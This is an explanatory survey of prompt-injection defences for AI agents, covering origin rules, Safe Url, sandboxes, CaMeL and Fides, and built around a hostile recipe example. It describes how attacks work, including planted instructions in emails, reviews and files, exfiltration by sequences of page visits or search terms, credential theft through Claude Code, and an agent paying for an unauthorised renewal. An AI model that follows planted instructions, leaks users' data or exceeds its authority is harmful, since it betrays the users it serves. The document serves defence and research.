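A new session begins with an empty context window. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check.

Meta's example is an agent that manages a user's email. A spam message contains instructions to collect private messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so a developer can stop it by restricting any one of them.

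| Properties the agent keeps | How the email agent could comply | Another of Meta's examples |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | It sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A travel assistant that asks before it books or pays |
| A and C | It works in a test environment without real email | A research assistant in a browser without the user's logins |
| B and C | It reads email only from trusted senders, such as close friends | A coding agent that filters its sources by author |

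The soup task needs all three properties, because the recipe is untrustworthy input, the supermarket account contains private data, and filling the cart changes something. So either the user would have to approve the additions to the cart, or the agent would have to fill a cart without signing in.

Splitting the task into two sessions helps only if ordinary code restricts what can pass between them. Suppose one session reads the recipe and writes a shopping list, and a fresh one signs in to the supermarket and buys what is on the list. The attacker influenced the list, so it is still untrustworthy input for the second session. If the code accepts only product names from the supermarket's catalogue, for example, the attacker could still choose groceries but couldn't give the second session instructions.

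Meta also allows an agent to change configuration within a session. For example, it might start by browsing the internet with no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens an internal system. This works for writing a research report but not for shopping for the soup ingredients, because the agent has to change the cart after reading the recipe.

Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, spam, or less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. An agent that follows the rule can still fail if its user approves a warning without reading it. Meta also expects that the rule won't fit some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve anything. The company presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

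Least privilege is still necessary because the three properties are broad. A grocery account and medical records both count as private data, and adding soup to a cart and making a bank transfer both count as changes of state. A developer can therefore satisfy the rule by restricting one of the three and still give the agent far more access than its task requires.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

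David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. For example, when an agent reads a recipe on recipes.example, it loses access to the user's supermarket account, because the site's owner has no right to change the user's cart.

The agent could still look up prices or fill a cart without signing in, because anyone, including the recipe's author, can visit the supermarket's public pages. This makes the rule more useful here than the extended same-origin policy, which would stop the agent from opening the supermarket's site at all.

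If the agent reads text by several people, one extension is to leave it only the privileges they all share. After reading a few web pages, it could do little more than any member of the public. To regain its privileges, it would have to start again with a context window that contained no text from those pages.

### Safe Url and leaks through permitted requests

OpenAI's Safe Url checks the address an agent is about to open. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many reputable sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so a request to a trusted site can end up on an attacker's server. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

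Safe Url therefore checks whether the exact address was already public. OpenAI runs a crawler that records addresses on the open web and has no access to users' conversations. If an address is in the crawler's index, it probably doesn't contain a secret from this user's chat, and the agent may open it automatically. Otherwise, OpenAI's software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI says the same mechanism covers pages the agent opens in Atlas, and searches and page visits in ChatGPT's Deep Research.

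Safe Url would allow the soup task, perhaps with some interruptions. A search for smoked paprika may produce an address that contains those words and isn't in the index. Some website owners also ask OpenAI not to index their sites, and ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every link to them. A warning doesn't always mean something is wrong. In an example from OpenAI, a link to a car search contains the fact that the user lives in London, which the search service may need to find a suitable car.

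OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak data through the URL itself. The recipe page could still get the agent to open the user's webmail, whose URL may well be public, and email the attacker. Safe Url isn't designed to catch a message typed into a form, so other safeguards would have to stop that attack.

An agent can also leak data through its choice of public addresses. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's blog post, describes a bypass that OpenAI acknowledges. An attacker needs 36 pages already in the index, one for each letter and digit. The planted instructions tell the agent which page stands for which character, and the agent opens them in the order that spells out the secret. None of the addresses contains private data, but the attacker can read the secret from the sequence of visits.

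The blog suggests storing each page for a few minutes, or not letting the agent open the same address twice in a session. Either would make it harder to spell out a word with repeated letters through page visits. An attacker could get around this by using a separate set of pages for each position, and 100 pages would cover any ten-digit phone number. Embrace The Red still calls the check a significant improvement. It slows leaks, and a long series of odd page visits is easier to notice than one request containing the secret.

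Rules that permit whole sites leave more room for leaks. In one test, Trail of Bits had an agent search Google for private data combined with very rare words. Google gives website owners statistics on the searches in which their pages appear, so an attacker whose page contains the rare words can watch those statistics for searches that include them. The agent contacted only Google, which almost any list of permitted sites would include. Attackers can also split a secret across several requests, which weakens any check that examines each request separately.

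### Browsing while logged out

An agent can't misuse an account it isn't signed in to. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas can work inside the user's own browser, but users can also run it logged out, which OpenAI recommends when a task doesn't need their accounts. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent in a separate browser, where it can't read or change the user's cookies, browsing history or stored website data.

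For the soup, the agent could read the recipe and fill a guest cart, if the supermarket offers one. The user would then sign in and check out. Many other tasks, such as finding an old invoice or rescheduling a delivery, can't be done as a guest.

As a middle ground, Trail of Bits suggests that the user sign in again, inside the separate browser, when the agent needs an account. If the user signs in only to the supermarket, a hostile recipe page may be able to misuse that account, but it can't reach the webmail or the bank. This is close to what Agent Origin Sets are meant to achieve, and it doesn't require a model to decide which sites are relevant. The extra login is a nuisance for a weekly shop but seems reasonable for an agent that will spend an hour reading unfamiliar websites.

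### What the hostile recipe page could still do

| Rule | Can the agent fill the cart? | What the attacker could still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets, both lists | Yes, with approval before payment | Unwanted items in the cart |
| Agent Origin Sets, writable list only | Yes, with approval before payment | Unwanted items, and the home address typed into the recipe site |
| Extended same-origin policy | No | Theft of anything already in the chat |
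| SOPGuard | Yes, after the user approves the typing | Unwanted clicks at the supermarket |
| Agents Rule of Two | Only with approval or without signing in | Whatever the user approves by mistake |
| Privilege-drop rule | Only without signing in | Unwanted items in a guest cart |
| Safe Url | Yes, perhaps with warnings | Unwanted items, and misuse of the user's webmail |
| Logged-out browsing | Only a guest cart | Unwanted items, and theft of anything already in the chat |

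Any rule that lets the agent fill the cart without someone checking each item can let the stock cubes in. These rules depend on where data comes from and where it goes, and an ingredient list is supposed to go from the recipe to the supermarket. The attacker doesn't need hidden instructions, because the recipe can call for that brand of stock cubes. The damage here is small, because the user can look through the cart before paying.

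The home address is better protected. To steal it, the attacker needs the agent to see the address on the supermarket's site and then send it somewhere the attacker can read. Agent Origin Sets with both lists block the most direct route, because the agent can't type on the recipe site. But if the supermarket's site has a public review page, the agent could post the address there without leaving a permitted origin. Chrome's agent tries to ask the user before sending messages and taking other consequential actions, so this attack might depend on whether it recognizes posting a review as one of them.

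### Strangers' text on trusted sites

So far the attacker has owned the recipe site. Suppose instead that the recipe is harmless and the attacker has written a review of lentils on the supermarket's site. Rules based on origins now give much less protection, because they treat the reviewer's words as the supermarket's. With Agent Origin Sets, the hostile text comes from an origin where the agent may click and type and the user's account is open. The extended same-origin policy would still stop the agent if it had read the recipe. But if the user had pasted the ingredients into the chat, the supermarket would be the only site the agent had read, and the policy would allow any request to the supermarket that the attacker had written into the review. Trail of Bits' Instagram attack exploited the same weakness through a direct message.

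The privilege-drop rule handles this case better in principle because it depends on who wrote the text rather than on the site's address. But if the agent applies it strictly, it loses access to the cart after reading one review, even on a site the user trusts. The harness would also need a record of who wrote each sentence on the page, which browsers don't keep.

Zverev and colleagues measured how much SOPGuard, a defense based on origins, misses. They built 28 linked websites and 56 attacks, which they placed on attackers' sites, in users' posts and in frames on trusted pages. They made the strong assumption that the attacker chose the model's output whenever the model had read hostile text. Across five recent models, 53.2% to 73.2% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard. It doesn't check data that stays on one site, or actions, such as clicks, that carry no text from elsewhere.

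An ordinary user faces a lower risk than these percentages, because a real model would resist many of the attacks. Zverev and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own system, partly with attacks that SOPGuard was not designed to stop. Even so, if more than half of a varied set of attacks can succeed without violating the same-origin policy, an agent needs some other limit as well.

One possibility is to set limits within a page. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that sits between the agent and the browser and works on existing websites without help from their owners. The filter relies on the tree structure of a web page, in which each button sits inside a section, which sits inside a larger section, and so on up to the whole page.

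For each button or link, Prismata gives a model the user's task, the element and the chain of sections around it. The model then decides whether the task could require that element. It receives nothing else from the page, so a hostile review can't influence whether the "change password" button is enabled unless the review is part of that button's chain. Villa and colleagues sampled more than 90,000 pieces of untrusted content on over 1,500 popular sites and found that only 1.2% were in such a chain.

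To handle those cases, Prismata also labels text by who probably wrote it: the site's developer, a user, a marketplace seller or an outside party such as an advertiser. It works down from the top of the tree and hides each section's contents from the labeling model until the section has a label. A heading such as "Reviews" is often enough to mark everything below it as strangers' text before the model reads any of it. A section can't get a more trusted label than its parent. Prismata then removes the strangers' text if the task doesn't need it. Otherwise, the agent may read that text but can't click on anything in it.

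Ordinary code then rejects clicks on anything the agent isn't allowed to use. Villa and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the chains they sampled still contain hostile text with no warning sign above it. In their main tests, Prismata cut the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When not under attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. Both completion rates are low, so they are weak evidence of how much Prismata would hinder an agent that usually succeeds.

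Villa and colleagues assume that the website is trustworthy, so Prismata isn't meant for a recipe site the attacker owns. It also can't withhold text the task requires. If the user asks for the best-reviewed stock cubes, the agent has to read the reviews, and a few dozen fake ones may be enough to make it choose the attacker's brand. Villa and colleagues regard dealing with fake reviews as a job for the shop's moderators and the model's judgement.

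## What does an operating-system sandbox add for agents that run code?

A harness can reject a click because it carries out every click itself. It has less control over a coding agent, because a single command can start a program that opens thousands of files. When the agent installs a software package or runs a project's tests, it may execute code that neither the user nor the model has read. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't control the programs that the command starts. Attackers often exploit this lack of control by using a permitted tool to reach a restricted one.

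An operating-system sandbox closes this route. A program can't open a file or contact a server without going through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The harness sets rules for the agent's command, and the kernel applies them to every program the command starts, even if someone has fooled the model.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. A sandbox that blocked access to either the credentials file or the outside address would have stopped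 the theft.

### Agents with all of the user's rights

Many people run agents without such limits. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenClaw and similar agents have all the rights of the user who starts them. The same is true of every part of the harness, including the code that builds prompts, loads add-ons, fetches web pages and checks permissions. An error in any of these parts can expose everything the user can reach, much as an error anywhere in sshd could once expose the whole machine.

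The OpenClaw project published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, almost six a day. Researchers recovered the faulty code for 446 of them, including 12 critical flaws and 134 of high severity. The largest group, 77 flaws, let someone bypass an authorization check. Another 31 let an attacker use a file path to get outside the permitted folder, and 30 let an attacker run commands. An attacker can exploit flaws like these even if the model refuses every dangerous instruction.

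Ordinary scanning tools missed most of the flaws. Two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, detected 21.7% and 13.8%, respectively, of the 217 most recent advisories, which the researchers had set aside for testing. With added rules written for agents, they detected 66.8% and 75.1%. This scoring was generous, since a warning anywhere in a file that the developers later fixed counted as a detection. On OpenClaw's current code, each improved scanner produced at least about 3,500 warnings. The researchers checked 50, and only 6 pointed to the kind of flaw the rule was meant to find.

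The audit covered only OpenClaw, so it doesn't show whether other agents are better or worse. But Anthropic reports three cases in which Claude Code ran code from a downloaded project before the user agreed to trust the folder. A sandbox around the agent's commands wouldn't contain errors like these, because they are in the harness. NVIDIA therefore recommends putting the whole harness inside the sandbox, along with everything it starts.

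### Files, network traffic and credentials

A typical sandbox lets an agent's commands write only to the project folder and a folder for temporary files. It also lets them reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic only to servers on an approved list.

Limits on file access and network access are each weak without the other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a fooled agent with open network access could send the user's login keys to an attacker, while one with open file access could escape the sandbox and then gain network access. For example, it could add a command to a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal window, and that command would then run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA also wants the operating system to block every change to the agent's own configuration files, including those in the project folder,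 because they can contain commands that run outside the sandbox.

A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files and network, but it usually shares the computer's kernel. An attacker who finds a bug in that kernel may be able to take over the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the attacker would also have to break through the software that separates the virtual machine from the real one. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines for agents because agents routinely run unknown code. It considers the delay a virtual machine adds modest compared with the time the model takes to respond.

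Credentials need separate protection because a developer's machine often holds access keys that any command can read. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of the real key. The command includes the placeholder in its request, and the proxy replaces it with the key only if the user has approved the destination server. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, and Anthropic still describes the decryption setting as experimental.

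Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code has a similar arrangement for Git, the system programmers use to track and share code. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the agent's request, including, for example, whether it sends code only to the agent's working branch. The proxy then attaches the real access token and forwards the request to GitHub. As with the login cookies that Chrome keeps from renderers, an attacker can't steal the token, but a fooled agent can still use it during the session.

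### Sandlock and tasks split into stages

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay of a few tenths of a second for each one is noticeable. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, describe a faster sandbox for commands on a developer's own Linux machine. It doesn't need administrator rights. They give these approximate startup times:

| Method | Kernel | Startup time |
|---|---|---|
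| Sandlock | The computer's own | 6 ms |
| Firejail or bubblewrap, two older process sandboxes | The computer's own | 30 ms |
| Firecracker, a small virtual machine | A separate one | 100 ms |
| gVisor, which handles most kernel requests in a separate program | A software kernel on top of the computer's own | 200 ms |
| Docker container without administrator rights | The computer's own | 300 ms |

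Sandlock fixes some rules before a command starts, such as which folders the command may read, and the kernel enforces these directly. When a decision depends on what the command does, such as which server it tries to contact, the kernel pauses the command and passes the request to a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox. The supervisor can also filter individual web requests.

A malicious program might submit a permitted address for checking, then swap in another before the kernel uses it. The supervisor prevents this by copying the address, checking the copy and opening the connection itself. Sandlock refuses any request it has no safe way to check.

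The supervisor can also tighten the rules while a command is running. For example, it can allow network access while the agent installs packages, then remove it when the tests start. It can also hold back a command's file changes until the user accepts or discards them.

A single sandbox is less useful when a task needs private data, untrusted text and outside communication, the combination that Meta's Rule of Two restricts. For such tasks, Wang and Zheng propose splitting the work into stages, each in its own sandbox, with a channel that passes one stage's output to the next. Only a stage that never receives the untrusted text has network access.

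Suppose an agent has to compare a stranger's bug report with a company's private logs and post the likely cause on a public website. The work is split into two stages. The first stage can read the report and the logs but has no network access. It passes a short explanation to the second stage, which can post to the website but can't open the logs. If the report contains hidden instructions to upload the logs, the first stage can't carry them out.

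But the hidden instructions might get the first stage to put a password from the logs into its explanation, which the second stage would then post. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock limits what each stage can reach but not what it passes on. A developer could reduce this risk by having ordinary code accept only a cause from a fixed list. The developer also has to divide the work sensibly between stages, because Sandlock can't determine which stage needs the network.

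In tests on one workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, while Docker took 44 times as long as Sandlock to run it. A database handled 75,200 writes a second in Sandlock and 75,500 with no sandbox. In Docker, it ran at about 76% of the unsandboxed speed. When the supervisor had to check network traffic, the round trip for a small message rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The added delay makes no practical difference to an agent, since a call to its model takes at least a tenth of a second.

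There is less evidence for Sandlock's security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as whether a command could read a folder it had no permission for. Sandlock enforced its rules in all ten, but the checks don't show how well it would resist someone trying to break out. Sandlock also isn't designed to withstand attacks on the kernel. Wang and Zheng still recommend small virtual machines for computers shared by customers who may attack one another.

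### Access that outlives the step that needed it

Sandbox rules often stay the same for a whole task, even if the agent needs a particular file for only one step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes taking such access back with PORTICO, a system that sits between the model and its tools and follows a contract written for the task.

In his main example, a programmer asks an agent to add a timeout setting to one file and carry the change through to a second. At first the agent can use only the first file and its tests, but the contract lets it request the second file. When the agent does so, PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file and that period of access. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle, and any later attempt to use it fails. The contract never allows access to a nearby file of packaging notes, so PORTICO refuses it.

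The handle is a capability in Hardy's sense that expires. The model can't extend it by saying that the work isn't finished, because PORTICO relies on trusted events, such as a person's approval or the result of a test that PORTICO started.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access but never cancelled it. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to read the temporary file again, PORTICO refused every time, while the other version always allowed it. In another test, a model received a hostile instruction to reuse an old handle to change a file, alter Git's data or contact a server. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, which all succeeded in the version without cancellation.

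These results follow almost directly from the design, so they confirm that cancellation works but don't show how often agents misuse old access in practice. The drop in task success is more informative. On coding tasks that often needed extra access partway through, agents with PORTICO succeeded in 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for agents with a fixed list of permissions. In 42 trials on real software projects, agents succeeded 31 times with cancellation and every time without it. Some failed because the contract ended their access too early and gave them no way to regain it.

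Cancelling access also doesn't remove what the agent has already read. The file's contents may still be in the context window.

### What vendors offer

Claude Code's sandbox runs on macOS and Linux, and on Windows through the Windows Subsystem for Linux. According to Anthropic's documentation, it is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools follow separate rules, so blocking a file in the sandbox doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it. Li and colleagues found the reverse gap, where the shell got around the file tool's limits.

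Some of Claude Code's sandbox defaults are permissive. Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and in one mode it can do so without approval. Organizations can change all of these settings. Network access is stricter by default, because the list of permitted servers starts empty.

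The sandbox was partly a response to approval fatigue. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each file change, command and network connection, and they approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%. This makes Claude Code more convenient, but it's only indirect evidence of better security, since Anthropic doesn't report whether users read the remaining requests more carefully.

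Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a stronger boundary because its users are less likely to understand shell commands. It runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has shared, and it keeps credentials outside the machine. This isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring what happened inside the virtual machine.

Microsoft has taken an approach closer to Android's, which gives each app its own user identity. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes giving agents "a separate standard account on your device", so that Windows can set permissions for the agent and the user separately. The agent also works in its own desktop session. According to *Experimental Agentic Features* (Microsoft, 2025), an agent can request access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Downloads, and by default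 Windows asks the user before granting it. Access to these folders is still broad for an agent that needs one file. As of December 2025, the feature was a preview that an administrator had to turn on.

OpenAI's August 2026 guide *Agent security in the enterprise* warns companies that a harness doesn't provide isolation by itself. It recommends credentials that cover a single task, expire quickly and stay out of the context window. It also treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate jobs, because another service may still hold a valid token that the agent obtained before it was stopped, and work already under way may continue if the company only revokes the credential.

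### Harmful requests to permitted services

The kernel can enforce rules about files and connections, but it has no information about what a request is for. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can still leak data that the agent can read.

An outside researcher demonstrated this in Cowork. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder, and used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's servers, so the data got out even though, according to Anthropic, the sandbox worked perfectly.

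Anthropic fixed this by having the proxy accept only requests that carry the session's own token. It also concluded that permission to contact a server amounts to permission to use every function on it. The proxy, which Anthropic had written itself, had failed, but the virtual machine had not been breached. The boundary is also harder to enforce against more capable models.

The new check works because Cowork has only one legitimate token for Anthropic's servers. It wouldn't help if a fooled agent used the user's own GitHub account to post private code in a public project, because the server would be on the list and the credentials would be valid. Anthropic notes that when hostile text leads an agent to leak data, the log may show only a successful, authorized request.

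A request of this kind can cause trouble even without an attacker. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and discovers that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. The agent needs the service for its work, so it tries to pay for a renewal. The company may have approved the supplier and the amount, but nobody has authorized the agent to enter into a new contract. The sandbox cannot distinguish this payment from one for an ordinary invoice.

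## Can an agent plan its actions without seeing untrusted pages?

OpenSSH and Chromium put the code that reads untrusted data in one process and the privileges in another. A sandbox alone can't do the same for an agent, because a single model both reads the pages and chooses the actions. Some researchers have therefore divided the work between two models. One can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads that text but has no tools.

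### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed this split in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The privileged model, or planner, receives the user's request and decides which tools to use. The quarantined model, or reader, processes emails and web pages, and Willison assumed it could "go rogue at any moment". A controller between them, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes material to the models.

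Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The planner requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as $VAR1, and gives the planner only that name. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the reader, stores the reader's summary as $VAR2, and shows it to the user when the planner tells it to. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, that instruction reaches only the reader, which can't delete anything.

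The planner must not see the summary either, because a compromised reader could copy the attacker's instruction into it. Willison allowed one exception, for when the reader has to choose from a fixed list of categories, since the controller can check that the answer is on the list before passing it to the planner. The monitor in OpenSSH similarly accepts only certain requests from the process that reads network traffic.

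Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets outside text reach the planner would undo the protection. A hostile email could also get the model that reads it to write a summary that tricks the user into pasting private data into an attacker's website.

### How CaMeL checks where a value came from

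Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, pointed out a further flaw. Willison (2025) retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

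The planner can't read the notes, so it has the reader find the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the reader may return the attacker's address instead. The agent then sends the document to the attacker, even though it followed the planned steps correctly.

Security engineers distinguish control flow (the choice and order of actions) from data flow (the movement of values into those actions). Using two models protects the control flow but not the data flow. Bernstein accepted that a compromised address parser could output any address, because the sender of a message can choose that address anyway. But someone who can edit the meeting notes has no right to choose who receives the user's document.

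CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues built, adds a check on the values. It would handle the request like this:

1. The planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. It hasn't seen the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It opens the notes and tags their contents with their source and the people allowed to read them.
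3. The program asks the reader for Bob's address. The answer must have the form of an email address, and the interpreter tags it as derived from the notes.
4. The program gets the document's name in the same way and fetches the document, which has its own tag.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might allow email only to addresses the user already trusts, or only to people who may read the document. If the address fails the check, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

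If Bob is a trusted contact, the agent sends the document without interrupting the user. If the reader returned an attacker's address, the last step catches it. CaMeL calls its tags capabilities, but they describe a value, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access to an object. The tags give the harness a partial record of whose words led to an action, which it lacks in an ordinary agent.

The policy doesn't check whether the notes are true, so an attacker could replace the document's name with that of another document Bob is allowed to read. The tags would still satisfy the policy, but Bob would get the wrong document. CaMeL also treats whatever the user types as trusted, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists as one of three gaps in the system's security. CaMeL therefore wouldn't have detected the attack in Anthropic's internal exercise, where an employee pasted a hostile prompt into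 Claude Code.

### What CaMeL achieved and what it cost

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace, where testers plant injections in the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in this 2025 evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had changed. The other counted as a success only because the agent quoted a hotel review that contained the planted text.

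*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security measures in CaMeL and similar designs reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

Later tests by other researchers found larger drops in the share of tasks completed. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. With its policies off, it completed 67% of tasks with one model and 71% with the other. With the policies on, it blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% of tasks with either model. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that when an adapted CaMeL was run on the whole benchmark, none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Both groups compared CaMeL with their own systems, and the number of tasks completed depends heavily on how strict the policies are. Still, a user would probably give up on an assistant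 that failed at most of its tasks.

Garby and colleagues also examined 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack to work out which part of the design stops which attacks. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that the user's task doesn't require, such as a transfer of money when the user asked for a summary of recent transactions. The planner never sees the attack, so the attack can't make it add that action to its program. In the other 47, the program may already contain an action the attacker can use, so stopping the attack depends on the policies.

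Separating the models can fail even in the easier cases if the planner lets untrusted data choose the agent's actions. In one task, the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner couldn't see the instructions in advance, so it wrote a program with a branch for every tool and let the file's contents select the branch. With the policies off, this restored the attacker's control over the agent's actions.

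CaMeL's tracking has gaps too. Suppose a program sets a note to "rich", changes it to "poor" if the user's bank balance is low, and sends an email only if the note still reads "rich". When the balance is low, CaMeL marks the note as derived from the balance. When the balance is high, the step that changes the note never runs, so CaMeL leaves the note unmarked, and sending the email reveals that the user is rich. This is probably hard to exploit, because the planner writes the program and the attacker can't instruct the planner. But it means that an unmarked value can still reveal private data.

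Garby and colleagues closed such gaps by writing an interpreter in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. They proved that secret data can't affect what an outsider observes, except through whether the program finishes. Their agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Before it could have seen any hostile text, its planner may declare that the program can rely on certain outside data. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following a file's instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file, much as in one of the two successful attacks on CaMeL. Tracking where data came from can't stop this attack without also blocking the task, because the user did tell the agent to follow the file.

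*CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL by adding checks on a program before it runs, and Google drew partly on CaMeL for the critic in Chrome's agent.

### Fides and tasks that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL's planner commits to a program before anything runs, which is a problem when the right action depends on what the agent will read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft system whose planner chooses one action at a time.

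Fides labels data as trusted or untrusted and tracks who may read it. The planner sees trusted results directly, while untrusted results stay hidden behind variable names. The planner can open a variable if it needs to, but Fides then treats all its later decisions as influenced by untrusted text, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. This is a little like David C's rule that a model's privileges drop when it reads untrusted text, except that the Fides planner can delay or avoid reading it.

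For example, an agent can forward three emails to a colleague without any model reading them, because the planner only passes on the variable. It can also send a summary that the reader writes and the planner never sees. But if the user wants a calendar entry only when one of the emails contains a meeting request, the planner needs information from the emails. Fides can restrict the reader's answer to yes or no and show the planner only that. An attacker might cause the wrong answer, but a yes or no can't contain instructions.

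Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without using these yes-or-no answers. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no policies, and 21 succeeded against Fides with its policies off. None succeeded with the policies on, after the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. The next table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

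| Setting | Tasks whose steps depend on data the agent reads | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies on | Fides, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data let Fides complete more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies, except in travel. The policies rarely interfered with travel tasks, and GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With the stronger model o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks. The banking and Slack results are harder to improve with a better model, because over 40% of those tasks require reading outside data to determine what to do.

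Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Fides, argue that such comparisons make the undefended agent look better than it is. It gets credit for every payment it makes, although a careful user would want to approve those payments first. Their agent, Prudentia, gives the planner the policies so that it can plan around them, and lets it ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten chores, the user answers one question instead of ten. Compared with Fides, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without any approval and cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. However, a user who vouches for an email without reading it closely may approve ten bad actions at once.

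### When one protected agent instructs another

Many systems now use one agent to coordinate several specialist agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) showed that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't necessarily protect the group.

In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One specialist agent queries the database and another sends messages. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database. The planners of the coordinator and the database agent never see it, as CaMeL intends. But the coordinator's program pastes the summary, which contains the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent, and that agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user. It writes a program that sends the summary to Julie and also emails it to an outsider.

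The fix is to split each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving planner reads the instruction but can't see the variables, which hold values from tools. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and values keep their tags when they move between agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the new protocol. Most of the improvement came from older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. *APPA* (2026) leaves AgentDojo out of its evaluation partly because leading models now resist the benchmark's stock attacks unaided. AgentDojo results are therefore little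 help in measuring how much security these designs add to a current model.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The new protocol lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Stronger models seem to be better at writing programs for data they can't see. The tests didn't include any policies on data, which would probably lower success rates further. Most failures occurred because a result showed that an extra action was needed and the agent's program had no branch for it.

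### Why screens are harder than named tools

The agents described so far used named tools with defined inputs, such as one that sends an email to a given address. Many other agents operate ordinary programs by looking at the screen and clicking, and the effect of a click depends on what is under it. These agents normally look at the screen before every action, but a planner that must not see untrusted content can't look at the screen.

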